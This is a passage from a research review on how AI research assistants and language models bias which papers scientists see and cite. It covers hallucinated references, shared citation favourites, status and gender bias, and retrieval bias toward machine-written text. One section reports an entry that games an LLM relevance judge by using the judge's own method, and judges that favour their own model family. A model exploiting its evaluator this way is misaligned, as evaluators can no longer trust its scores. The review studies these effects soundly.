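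The analysis covers 707 proposals in 12 challenges. An expert panel shortlisted 110 of them, or 16%, for novelty and likely impact. Software used shared topics to measure how far each inspiration was from the challenge description.

Proposals that drew on more distant inspirations were less likely to make the shortlist. For each standard unit of average distance, the log-odds fell by 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.71). This would reduce a 16% chance to about 11% (range 9% to 15%). The pattern was similar in all 12 challenges and held after adjusting for comments from other users and for whether the proposal built on other shortlisted ones.

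People chose their own inspirations, so the result is a correlation. Contributors with weak ideas may have looked at more distant sources. The result is still evidence against the view that the best ideas usually come from the most distant sources.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Chan, Dow and Schunn had conflicting results. Most had 12 or fewer people in each group, and the results of the four larger ones were evenly split. Chan and Schunn (2015) suggest that combining distant concepts may make ideas more novel but not more creative, because creative ideas must also be useful. Seeing examples of any kind can also narrow the range of people's ideas. In *Fixation or inspiration* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), a meta-analysis of 43 design studies, people who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories.

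Katherine Fu and colleagues argued in 2013 that sources at a moderate distance work best, after an experiment in which far sources led to less novel and lower-quality ideas than near ones. The phone-case experiment fits this view. Word matching gave near examples, random choice gave far ones, and purpose matching gave examples in between, which led to the best results. The partial matches in the study by Kang and colleagues also fit.

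The OpenIDEO results fit less well with the idea that a moderate distance works best. The inspirations ranged from existing solutions to remote observations, and the chance of success fell as distance increased. If there is a best distance, it must be near the close end of that range. However, Chan, Dow and Schunn fitted a steady trend, which could have missed a small peak. The idea is also hard to disprove while every study measures distance differently, because researchers can always call whatever distance worked "moderate" afterwards.

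A better explanation is that a source's fit with the problem matters more than its distance. On OpenIDEO, an inspiration counted as far if it shared few topics with the challenge, whether or not the two shared any useful structure. One far inspiration for a challenge on electronic waste was about how people attach emotional value to relationships and objects. Most distant sources probably fit badly, which would explain why they did worse on average. Purpose matching may have helped in the phone-case experiment because it is meant to find the distant sources that do fit.

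None of these studies tests this explanation directly. A good test would give researchers both near and far papers, and half of each kind would meet the constraints of their problem. If fit is what matters, the traffic paper should help the hospital researcher about as much as a paper from another hospital that fits equally well. It might help more, because she is less likely to know it already.

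### Analogies from language models

In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) tested whether analogies help language models themselves come up with ideas. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to propose solutions to 50 research problems.

The analogical method applies structure-mapping in two steps. The model first finds a problem in another field with some of the same relations, then looks for a solution there. For example, one model compared a drug spreading from an implant into healthy tissue to chemicals leaking from an underground tank towards protected water, and borrowed a method that environmental engineers use to predict where pollution will go.

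For comparison, the models also answered with no special instructions and with instructions to look in other fields but not to construct an analogy. Each method produced 150 solutions per problem, many of them nearly the same. A diversity measure estimated about 6 truly different answers with no special instructions, 8 when the models were told to look in other fields, and 16 with analogies.

A language-model judge considered 50% to 69% of the analogical solutions novel, depending on which model produced them, compared with 22% to 38% when the models only looked in other fields and 2% to 9% when they had no special instructions. Human judges picked the analogical solution as more novel in 78% of comparisons with a solution from another field. They considered 67% of the analogical solutions reasonable, so about a third may not be worth trying.

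Shen and colleagues also implemented analogical solutions to four biomedical problems. One improved predictions of how cells respond to interventions by a factor of nearly 13 on some measures, and another set new records on two datasets of short strands of genetic material. Distant analogies can therefore produce methods that work, but four cases are too few to show how often they do. We can also learn little about people from this experiment, because the models found their own analogies and no researcher had to recognise the value of an unfamiliar paper.

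### When researchers carry out the ideas

Most of these studies have people rate ideas but don't test them. An idea can get a high rating for being new and plausible even if it would fail when tried. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), early studies found that language models' ideas seemed highly novel but were often less feasible than people's.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) reports a more demanding test. The organisers recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each of them to carry out an idea written by either another expert or a language model. Reviewers then scored the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average difference between these scores and those the ideas had received before they were carried out.

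| Score | Language models' ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone did the work, reviewers scored the language models' ideas higher on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards those ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how its experiments will turn out, and they were evidently too optimistic about the language models' ideas.

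The study compared language models with experts rather than distant ideas with near ones, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the 32% in Kang's study and the 78% in Shen's. Reviewers may also be too optimistic about an idea from a field they don't know, because they can't see what might go wrong. For example, a reviewer who had never worked in an emergency department might forget that some patients can't wait. Nobody has yet run an experiment that randomly assigns researchers to carry out near or distant ideas, which would show whether distant ideas lose more of their appeal when tried.

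Random assignment makes such a comparison fair, but it removes the researcher's choice of what to work on. A third-year doctoral student told Kang and colleagues that he or she wasn't looking for distant inspirations because the project was already well under way. A biologist who had just finished a doctorate thought such inspirations would be more useful to someone looking for a postdoctoral or faculty position. The hospital researcher might find the traffic paper fascinating but still choose to study nurse staffing, because she already has the data and her grant ends in a year.

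## Experiments on bias in how language models judge relevance

The hospital researcher can reject the traffic paper only if her assistant shows it to her. In many assistants, a language model makes the final selection by reranking the candidates and writing the summary. Some researchers skip the search and ask a chatbot for references, which it supplies from memory.

### References written from memory

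In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers. They asked it to suggest as many references as each paper has, 274,951 in total, without a search tool. Only 40% to 50% of the suggested references exist. Of the real ones, about 90% are among the most-cited 10% of papers from their field and year, and more than 60% are in the top 1%, over twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

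In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "Matthew effect" to the tendency of recognition to go to people who already have it. GPT-4o's references would strengthen that effect if researchers used them. Their titles were about as similar to the paper as those of its real references, so they weren't irrelevant. But only 8.78% were in the paper's own list, and 28.7% appeared for more than one paper.

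A model probably remembers famous papers better, so some of the invented references may be failed attempts to name obscure ones. A paper's own reference list also has room for obscure works that a shorter list of well-remembered papers lacks. Algaba and colleagues allowed for this difference in length. If GPT-4o produced 12 references that exist for a paper that has 30, they compared those 12 with the 12 most-cited of the 30. GPT-4o's references were still more highly cited.

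GPT-4o was the only model in that study. An earlier one, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2024), found the same preference in GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, even after adjusting for year, title length, number of authors and venue. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers ten newer models. The median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in the same fields has 50 to 100. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because highly cited papers appear more often in any reference list, including those that people write. Better recall evidently doesn't remove the bias, since the real references from the two models that invented the most had the lowest citation counts.

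*Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* (Mobini, Holst and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could tell GPT-4o's reference lists from real ones. The software was right 61% of the time when it used only the pattern of citations among the references, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding embeddings of the titles raised its accuracy to 93%. The lists therefore have a realistic citation structure but differ in subject matter. A simpler classifier using only the embeddings also recognised lists by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 77% accuracy.

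### Eleven models with similar favourites

When an assistant searches first, the model chooses from real papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied that choice using 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small neural network to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure and famous work. The models received real titles and abstracts with invented authors and randomly reassigned years, but no venues or citation counts.

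Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 60 short reviews and 60 position pieces. For each piece, the model received 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

Even a model with no preferences would cite some papers more than others by chance. Suppose each of four reviews cites one of four papers at random. The chance that they cite four different papers is only 9%, and on average the most-cited paper gets 53% of the citations. If a real model gave one paper all four citations, that paper's share would be 47 percentage points above the average expected by chance, compared with 75 points above an even split of 25%.

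Alemohammad and colleagues built their baseline in the same way. They replayed every piece 150 times with the same panel and number of citations, but picked the papers at random. In these replays the 12 most-cited papers, a tenth of the set, received 15.6% of the citations. When the models chose, the top tenth received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

Some papers received nothing at all. A given paper had a 1/4 chance of being in each panel, and an indifferent model would cite it about a third of the time when it was, so its chance of a citation was about 1/12 per piece. The chance of no citations in 120 pieces is then

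(11/12)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.00003

An indifferent model would almost never ignore any of the 120 papers. The real models each ignored between two and 20.

The limit of ten citations matters because, in trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and their choices seemed to show no preference. An assistant that shows a short list has a similar limit.

The models also largely favoured the same papers. The team measured each model's preference for a paper as the difference between the paper's citation rate and the baseline. These preferences had an average correlation of 0.65 between models, and the correlation was nearly as high for models from different companies as for models from the same company. The models favoured papers about core methods, such as "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features", and tended to ignore applications, such as a paper on detecting objects in 3D. A similar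 tendency could count against the traffic paper, which applies flow control to one kind of road.

### What mixing models can fix

Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether an assistant could cancel out individual models' quirks by using several models. They counted how many papers two ten-paper reference lists shared. If a model with no preference among papers chose from random panels, two of its lists would share 10 × 10 / 120 papers on average, or 0.83. Two lists by the same real model shared about 0.50 more papers than this baseline. When the lists came equally from all eleven models, they shared 0.36 more than the baseline, so mixing models removed only 28% of the excess.

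The best mixture dropped eight of the models, used only the three with the weakest preferences, and still kept 55% of the excess. The best single model kept 60%, so most of the improvement came from choosing a less selective model and little from combining models. The four models with the weakest preferences were also the oldest and lightest, so an assistant that switched to them might do worse at other tasks.

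### Repeated use

In a further experiment, eight of the models went through twelve rounds. After each round, the 120 pieces the model had written joined the collection, which grew to 1,440 papers. Panels remained random, so being cited did not make a paper more likely to appear again.

| Average across the eight models | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Real papers in a panel of 30 | 30 | 2.4 |
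| Share of displayed real papers that the model cited | 33% | 63% |
| Real papers' share of all citations | 100% | 15.6% |

The real papers got a smaller share of the citations, but each one was more likely to be cited when it appeared. A constant preference for real papers is enough to produce this pattern. If a model always chose real papers first, each paper in a panel with 30 real ones would have a one-in-three chance of getting one of the ten places. In a panel with only two real papers, both would get a place.

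To check this explanation, the team compared panels within the same round that by chance contained different numbers of real papers. Models cited a given real paper less often when its panel had more real papers, by up to three percentage points for each additional one. The effect was close to zero in models with little preference for real papers, as expected if the explanation is correct. The explanation doesn't cover why a model prefers real papers, which may simply be better than the generated ones.

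### A shared bias or a shared judgment of quality?

Some of the original 120 papers may also be better than others, which could explain why the models agree on them. Alemohammad and colleagues gave the same panels and limit to eight experts, who completed 53 of the 120 prompts. The tenth of papers that the experts cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random choice on those prompts and 24.5% to 31.9% for the models. The experts only had to pick papers, while the models had to write a text, but the models concentrated their choices about as strongly when they only picked papers.

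This comparison shows that experts didn't reproduce the models' favourites, but it doesn't provide a standard of quality. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The result was similar without that person, but each paper appears only about three times in the remaining 12 prompts, which is too few to reveal much of a preference. The experts' preferences in one half of the prompts also had almost no correlation (0.03) with those in the other half. People clicking at random would produce the same numbers, and so would careful people who chose ten papers to suit each panel.

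There may also have been few differences in quality to detect, because all 120 papers were on the topic and the prompts asked for general pieces, not for help with a specific problem.

Another possibility is that the models recognised the papers and remembered which ones people cite. To test this, the team had language models rewrite every title and abstract, then repeated the experiment with GPT-5 mini. Four of the rewrites kept the meaning but almost none of the wording, and the model's preferences on these correlated at 0.96 or higher with its preferences on the originals. When the team attached each abstract to a different paper's invented author, year and positions, the preference moved with the abstract. GPT-5 mini was therefore responding to content, not remembered phrases. But it could still have recognised a paper from its idea, and a genuine judgment of quality would also depend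 on content.

In the repeated-use experiment, models agreed much less about newly written papers, whose reputation they could not have learned, than about real papers (correlations of 0.20 and 0.68). This difference may not isolate the effect of reputation, however, because each model was apparently judging different new papers. The collection grew by 120 papers a round, whereas one shared by all eight models would have grown by 960.

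The evidence fits best with the models sharing an idea of what belongs in a general review. Leaving out 3D object detection is reasonable in a review of distillation, but unhelpful to somebody who works on object detection. Each of the 120 papers had at least 50 citations, so many authors had used work that some models never cited. Even a sound judgment has a drawback if every assistant makes it, because the same papers then go unread everywhere. Quality ratings from independent reviewers who didn't know the papers' citation counts would help to distinguish between the two readings.

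### Visible status and author names

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signs of status affect which papers language models recommend. Eight models each recommended one of ten papers for each of 250 computer science questions. The researchers then swapped the authors, affiliations, venues and citation counts between high-status and low-status papers, without changing the titles or abstracts. The swap changed 39.2% of recommendations overall, and 22% to 27% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

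Those percentages probably overstate the effect, because the models ran at default settings, where answers can vary between runs, so some recommendations would have changed anyway. Only 40.9% of the changes led to a higher-status paper, which a simple attraction to prestige wouldn't produce.

Another result from the study is more convincing. High-status papers made up 30% of the candidates. They received 52.1% of the recommendations when shown with their own details and 32.5% when shown with low-status details. Random variation would affect both conditions alike, so most of the drop must come from changing the details. Raising the status of middling papers had much less effect. Models chose these papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance.

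A strongly worded instruction to judge only the abstract reduced the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. It had a larger effect on the models' explanations, reducing mentions of status from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a user who checked only the explanations would think the problem was nearly solved. Removing status details from the model's input would be safer, though it wouldn't address preferences based on content.

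Names can affect a model's preferences even when they carry no information about status. In the experiment on distillation papers, invented details accounted for about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, mostly because of the surnames. *Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026) tested whether an author's apparent gender has an effect, using 660 papers from 22 fields. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku chose the most relevant references from each paper's real reference list, in which every author had an invented name that was clearly male or female. Each reference appeared under both kinds of name.

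The measure of bias is

(m − f) / (m + f)

where m and f are the rates at which the model chose papers with male and female names. When GPT-4o judged papers whose authors' gender was in the minority on the list, the result was 0.042. This means that it chose the papers with male names about 9% more often, since 1.042 / 0.958 is 1.09. The Claude models tended to favour whichever gender was in the majority, by about 3% to 6%. The differences were smallest in the social sciences, and asking the models to ignore gender helped little.

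When a list had equal numbers of male and female names, none of the models showed a significant difference. If GPT-4o simply preferred men, that preference should have appeared in balanced lists too. Perhaps a name affects the choice only when it stands out or fits in with the rest. These models are old by late 2026, so the effect sizes may not apply to current assistants.

### Machine-written text

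Several studies have found that neural retrievers rank a passage higher after a language model has rewritten it without changing its meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, traced this to training on relevance labels. They tested the retriever Contriever on scientific claims, with a human-written and a machine-written version of every passage in the collection. Before this training, it ranked a correct human-written passage first for 27.7% of claims and a correct machine-written one first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages that people marked as relevant, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

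Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same shift in three retrievers. They suggest the labels cause it. Passages that people marked as relevant tend to have more predictable wording than the rest of the collection, and so does machine-written text. A retriever that learns to associate predictable wording with relevance will therefore rank machine-written passages higher.

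Predictability can't be the whole explanation. In Huang and colleagues' data, it had a correlation of only about 0.03 with the retrievers' scores, and Xion and Nejdl found that it matched relevance hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues also found that the embeddings of relevant passages differed from those of irrelevant ones in a similar direction to how machine-written passages differed from human-written ones, so the retrievers may also be using other features of style.

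The bias toward machine-written text is small for scientific papers. In one collection, machine-written versions filled about 52% to 54% of the top five places, with higher ranks weighted more, when the retriever had this kind of training. General-purpose embeddings showed no consistent bias, and some were strongly biased toward human writing.

Language models that judge relevance may not share the bias. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 question-and-passage pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate the relevance of both versions. The rewritten passages received slightly lower ratings. The experiment tested only one pair of models, but they belong to the same family, where a preference for familiar writing seemed most likely.

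### Order and language

Balog and colleagues also describe a study in which the relevance of earlier documents in a batch affected how models rated later ones. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) lists this among several effects that resemble human cognitive biases, along with a bias related to how recent a document is. In the distillation experiment, order accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences. But that figure averages over many random orders, and the effect could be larger on the list a researcher gets from a single question, which reflects only one order.

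There is less evidence about language bias. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that on Portuguese collections, relevance labels from models and from humans produced similar rankings of search systems on three measures, but not on precision or recall in the top ten results. This doesn't show whether models would choose an English paper over an equally useful Portuguese one.

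### Language models as relevance assessors

Researchers who build search systems need very large numbers of relevance labels, which language models can produce cheaply. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) summarises the case for using these models. Their labels are often close to people's and mostly preserve comparisons between search systems, and the models are often more consistent with themselves than human assessors. Microsoft has reportedly used them for Bing since late 2022, with regular checks by trained people.

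The strongest claim for language models' relevance labels came from a test of 75 search systems at TREC 2024, part of a long-running series of search evaluations. Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the systems once with human labels and once with a language model's. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), which means they disagreed about the order of about 5.5% of pairs of systems. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model's labels could replace fully manual ones for comparing systems.

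Clarke and Dietz (2024) point out in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that bad systems are easy to rank. Among the top 20 systems, Kendall's tau between the rankings from LLM and human judgments fell to 0.51, which means they disagreed about roughly a quarter of pairs. Comparisons among top systems are the ones that matter to someone trying to improve on the best system. But people had judged only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement could be noise.

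Clarke and Dietz argue that judging relevance is the same task as reranking, so a system can use the judge's own method to get a high score. One entry did this on purpose and ranked fifth with the model's labels but 28th with human labels. They then simulated every system using the judge as its reranker. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the model's labels, where 1 is perfect, but 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

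In the same simulation, reranking with the model's labels also improved the systems as judged by people. A language model can therefore be good at reranking even if it is poor at evaluating rerankers.

Balog and colleagues tested whether language-model judges favour language-model rerankers. For comparison, they sorted results by human labels and then added deliberate errors. When human labels were used for scoring, several of these flawed rankings still beat every language-model reranker. When Gemini models were the judges, the rerankers beat even the error-free ranking, by 0.947 to 0.864 in one case. The test's design partly explains this contrast, because a ranking built from human labels must do well when the same labels score it. But *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested eight rerankers as judges and found that they favoured themselves and others from the same family, which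 that design can't explain.

Human assessors also disagree a lot, but their disagreements tend to average out over many queries, while mistakes that all models share don't. The eleven models favoured some of the same references when choosing them for a review, which is a reason to expect shared mistakes when models label search results, though that is a different task.

Some researchers would divide the work between people and models. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) describes a range of arrangements with different amounts of human involvement, and *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes the aim of sending people only the cases where the model has low confidence. This would save a lot of labour, but it would miss a shared bias if the model is confident when it rejects an unusual paper.

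### How labels can carry a bias into a retriever

Researchers use labels from language models to score retrievers and also to train them, as Jung and colleagues did in their work on finding analogies. Suppose a training set has 100 questions, each with two equally useful papers, one on general theory and one on an application. Each label marks one paper as right and the other as wrong. If people with varied tastes write the labels, they might choose each kind of paper 50 times, and the effects on training roughly cancel. If a single model writes them and chooses the theory paper 70 times, the retriever gets 40 more examples in favour of theory than against it, and may learn that theory papers are generally more relevant.

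Bias in the retriever does more damage than the same bias in a reranker, because even an unbiased reranker can't restore a paper the retriever left out.

Huang and colleagues' experiments show that retrievers can pick up accidental patterns in labels. Those labels came from people, so the experiments don't show how much a language model's labels would add to the problem. Balog and colleagues warn of a self-reinforcing loop when a model both labels the training data and judges the result. The retriever learns to return what the model rates as relevant, and the model then gives the retriever a high score.

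Huang and colleagues reduced the preference for machine-written text by choosing wrong answers that resembled the right ones in style, so that style could not be used to tell them apart. They also had some success removing the component related to this preference from the embeddings after training. A designer worried about how a model treats applied papers could use the first method by pairing applied papers with other applied papers. To check whether it worked, she would need labels from several people who know the field, because a second language model might well have the same preference as the first.

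## Experiments and models of how exposure shapes research

A biased assistant affects science only if showing people a paper changes what they do. The hospital researcher might open whatever comes first on her list, or she might read every title and choose the same papers regardless of their order. Some of the best evidence comes from a simpler kind of recommendation, the regular lists that announce new papers.

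### First place on a list

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) circulates economics papers before journals publish them. Every Monday it emails a list of the week's papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until 2015 the order of the list depended on when staff finished checking each paper, which authors couldn't predict. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues) used this nearly random order to compare papers from the same week. The first paper listed received 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations.

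These percentages are approximations taken directly from a logarithmic scale, and an exact conversion gives 39%, 34% and 31%. The effect on citations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 69%, is much less certain than the effect on views. Subscribers with university addresses favoured the first paper almost as strongly as everyone else, so expertise did little to reduce this effect.

Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found similar effects on arXiv, a website where physicists post new papers. arXiv lists each day's papers roughly in order of submission, and some authors submit just after the daily deadline to get first place. In astrophysics, these early papers had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for later ones. Authors probably do this with their best work, so Haque and Ginsparg looked separately at papers that reached the top by accident, on days when few authors rushed to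 submit.

| First paper on the list | Extra readers | Extra citations |
|---|---|---|
| NBER economics | 33% (views) | 27% |
| arXiv astrophysics, by accident | 53% (downloads) | 44% |
| arXiv particle physics, mathematical theory, by accident | 44% (downloads) | 38% |
| arXiv particle physics, theory closer to experiment, by accident | 46% (downloads) | 71% |

The astrophysics figures are based on only 147 papers. Days with few early submissions may also have had shorter lists, which would have given every paper more attention.

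Papers at the end of a list can also receive more citations than those in the middle. In the branch of particle physics closer to experiment, *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) reports a median of 12 citations for papers that were listed last without having been submitted at the last minute, and 6 for papers in the middle. The middle contained more papers from Asia, which received fewer citations on average, but European papers also received fewer citations in the middle than in first place.

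The effect lasts for years, which is surprising because an arXiv paper keeps its place in the list for only one day. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the extra readers produce a few early citations, which then attract more readers and more citations. They also point out that when a whole field reads the same list, its attention goes to the same papers, and that showing readers different orders would spread that attention out. The NBER has since randomised its order. An assistant can't simply do the same, because its ranking is meant to be informative.

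### The Wikipedia trial

List position affects whether people notice a paper, but that doesn't show whether reading about an idea changes their own work. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested this with a randomised trial. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. Thompson and Hanley uploaded about half, chosen at random, and held back the rest. They measured the cosine similarity between the words in each article and the words in chemistry papers from before and after the upload.

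The average similarity started at about 1.48%. For the articles Thompson and Hanley held back, it fell by 0.026 percentage points as chemists moved on to other subjects. For the uploaded articles, it rose by about 0.007 points. The difference of 0.033 points is only about 2% of the starting level, but the average includes many chemistry papers, most of which are unrelated to any one Wikipedia article. The change was concentrated among the most similar papers, and Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent.

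The estimated effect was largest in the papers' introductions and less than half as large in their methods sections, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two sections really differ. If they do, chemists may have used Wikipedia more to describe their work than to plan it. Many of the chemists had probably finished their experiments before the upload, because the papers came out only three to nine months after it. The trial could therefore detect a change in how they wrote about a project much more easily than a change in which project they chose.

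The Wikipedia articles also cited papers, so the trial randomised which papers got this extra exposure. Papers cited in the uploaded articles received 91% more citations than those in the articles held back, according to two of the three statistical models. In the third, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. With only 107 of these papers, a few highly cited ones can have a large effect on the comparison.

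A second set of 45 articles, on econometrics, drew so few readers that Thompson and Hanley considered the results too weak to interpret and put them in an appendix. The chemistry articles had more than thirty times as many views. Making an article available evidently does not ensure that people read it, and an assistant that lists the traffic paper 50th may have no effect on the hospital researcher.

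### More readers without more citations

Extra readers don't always lead to extra citations. Haque and Ginsparg describe a trial by Philip Davis and colleagues, who made randomly chosen papers in eleven journals free to read. These papers received more downloads than the others but no more citations a year later.

In a longer trial reported in 2024, Trevor Branch and other biologists with large Twitter followings repeatedly took five papers from the same journal and month and tweeted about one, chosen at random. Right after the tweets, the tweeted papers had 2.6 to 3.9 times as many downloads as the others. Three years later they had 7% to 12% more citations, depending on the database, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. A smaller trial with surgery papers had found a clear gain within a year, so the evidence on social media is mixed.

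Newspapers may have had more influence. During a 1978 strike at the *New York Times*, its journalists kept writing about new medical papers, but the articles never reached readers. Researchers could therefore separate the effect of publicity from the journalists' skill at picking important work. According to Thompson and Hanley, coverage in the newspaper raised a paper's citations by about 73% in the first year.

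Some of these differences may be due to who the extra readers are. Many people who follow a specialist list write papers on the same subject, while people who download a paper after seeing a tweet may never do so. A true gain of around 10% would also fit both the Twitter trial and the wide range for the NBER list, so the results conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who asks an assistant for papers is probably more like a reader of the NBER list, since she is looking for papers she can use.

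### How a question narrows its own answers

A list shows everyone the same papers, but an assistant's results depend on the question. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, of how people's beliefs affect what they search for. Someone who thinks caffeine is harmful is more likely to search for its risks than its benefits, and will then find mostly risks.

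People's searches leaned toward what they already believed, consistently but weakly. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of search terms leaned to one side. On the six assigned topics, the correlation between people's beliefs and the direction of their searches was between 0.13 and 0.24. When participants chose a food or drink they were unsure about, only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed.

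The choice of words had a larger effect on what people believed afterwards. In one study, 346 students in the Netherlands were randomly assigned to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

In another study, some participants used their own search terms and others searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". The balanced search weakened the link between participants' beliefs before and after searching, but only from 0.64 to 0.55 on the researchers' measure. A second search of their own did not weaken it.

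Leung and Urminsky also changed the results without telling users. When a custom search engine mixed in results from a balanced query, or a chatbot gave several points of view, people's average beliefs shifted and they rated the results as just as relevant and useful. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to include papers from other fields. But a shift in average belief doesn't show that people became better informed. The broader results also stayed on the topic people had asked about, such as caffeine, while the traffic paper is much further from the hospital researcher's question.

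But her question could narrow the results in a similar way. If she already thinks staff shortages cause crowding, she may ask how many more nurses the department needs. Even a perfect search would then return papers on staffing, and she might take the number of papers as evidence that staffing is the problem.

### Asking a chatbot

People may ask a chatbot more one-sided questions than they ask a search engine. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 people research a controversial subject, such as cancelling student debt, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of documents.

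The researchers measured bias as the percentage of each person's queries that favoured their existing view minus the percentage that went against it. The average was 1.5 points with the search engine, 15.0 with the plain chatbot and 16.2 with the one that gave sources. People typed longer and more opinionated questions to the chatbot, perhaps because it felt like talking to someone.

Participants' attitudes and essays did not differ noticeably between systems. But when they later read one article on each side, the chatbot users agreed more with the article on their own side than with the other, and by a wider margin than the search engine users did. Each person made only three or four queries, so a single query could change a person's score a lot. The search engine and the chatbot also retrieved documents by different methods. Search engine users could also be selective in what they clicked,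 and they clicked more often on articles that agreed with them.

In a second experiment, with 148 more people, the chatbot either agreed or disagreed with the user. When it agreed, the bias in queries rose to 42.9 points, from 15.6 with the neutral chatbot. When it disagreed, the bias was 12.3 points, only slightly less than with the neutral chatbot, although people wrote more balanced essays. An assistant that agrees with the hospital researcher's theory about nurses might therefore lead her to ask more questions about nurses, while one that disagrees might not broaden her search.

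### From reading to choosing a problem

Neither Leung and Urminsky nor Sharma and colleagues tested scientists choosing projects. Their participants were mostly online volunteers who spent a few minutes on a subject and had nothing at stake. A scientist choosing a project talks to colleagues, considers the available equipment and money, and may take months to decide, so she has many chances to correct a narrow search or to repeat it.

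The field studies observed researchers, but they measured attention, citations and wording, any of which can change without changing what people study. If the hospital researcher reads the traffic paper because it was listed first, she may cite it in one sentence of her introduction and keep counting nurses. The claim that assistants change which problems researchers choose is an inference from these smaller effects.

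Some historical evidence supports this inference. According to Thompson and Hanley, Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser found that when German science books became more accessible to American researchers, the Americans produced more papers, patents and doctorates in the subjects the books covered. New doctorates reflect researchers' choice of subject more directly than citations do. But gaining access to a book that was previously hard to get is a much bigger change than a paper moving from fifth to first in a list.

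A direct test would randomly assign research groups to receive different recommendations before they choose a project, then track their work for several years. It would need to record the projects they considered and dropped, because these wouldn't appear in a list of publications.

### When many groups use the same assistant

If recommendations influence which problems people study, an assistant can help each user and still make a field worse off. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed how this can happen in a mathematical model of algorithmic monoculture, where firms hiring from the same applicants all use the same algorithm. Each firm gains by replacing its own judgement with the more accurate shared algorithm, but once every firm has switched, the firms may hire worse people overall.

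A version for research needs two groups and three leads, only one of which is good. The groups choose in random order, and the second avoids the lead the first has taken. Suppose an assistant ranks the good lead first 70% of the time, second 15% of the time, and third 15% of the time. If both groups follow the assistant's ranking, they miss the good lead only when it is ranked third, so one of them finds it 85% of the time.

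Now suppose each group relies on its own judgement, which puts the good lead first only 60% of the time and in each of the other places 20% of the time. If the first group picks a bad lead, the second still has a 70% chance of preferring the good lead to the remaining bad one. The chance that one of them finds it is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

Together, the groups do better with the less accurate method because their mistakes are independent. But each group improves its own chance of finding the good lead by switching to the assistant, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to keep the less accurate method. This result depends on the numbers used. If the assistant ranked the good lead first 80% of the time, sharing the assistant would give a 90% chance of finding that lead and be better for everyone.

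Switching between assistants wouldn't necessarily restore the independence, given that the eleven language models in the distillation experiment largely favoured the same papers.

### Ten groups and one best lead

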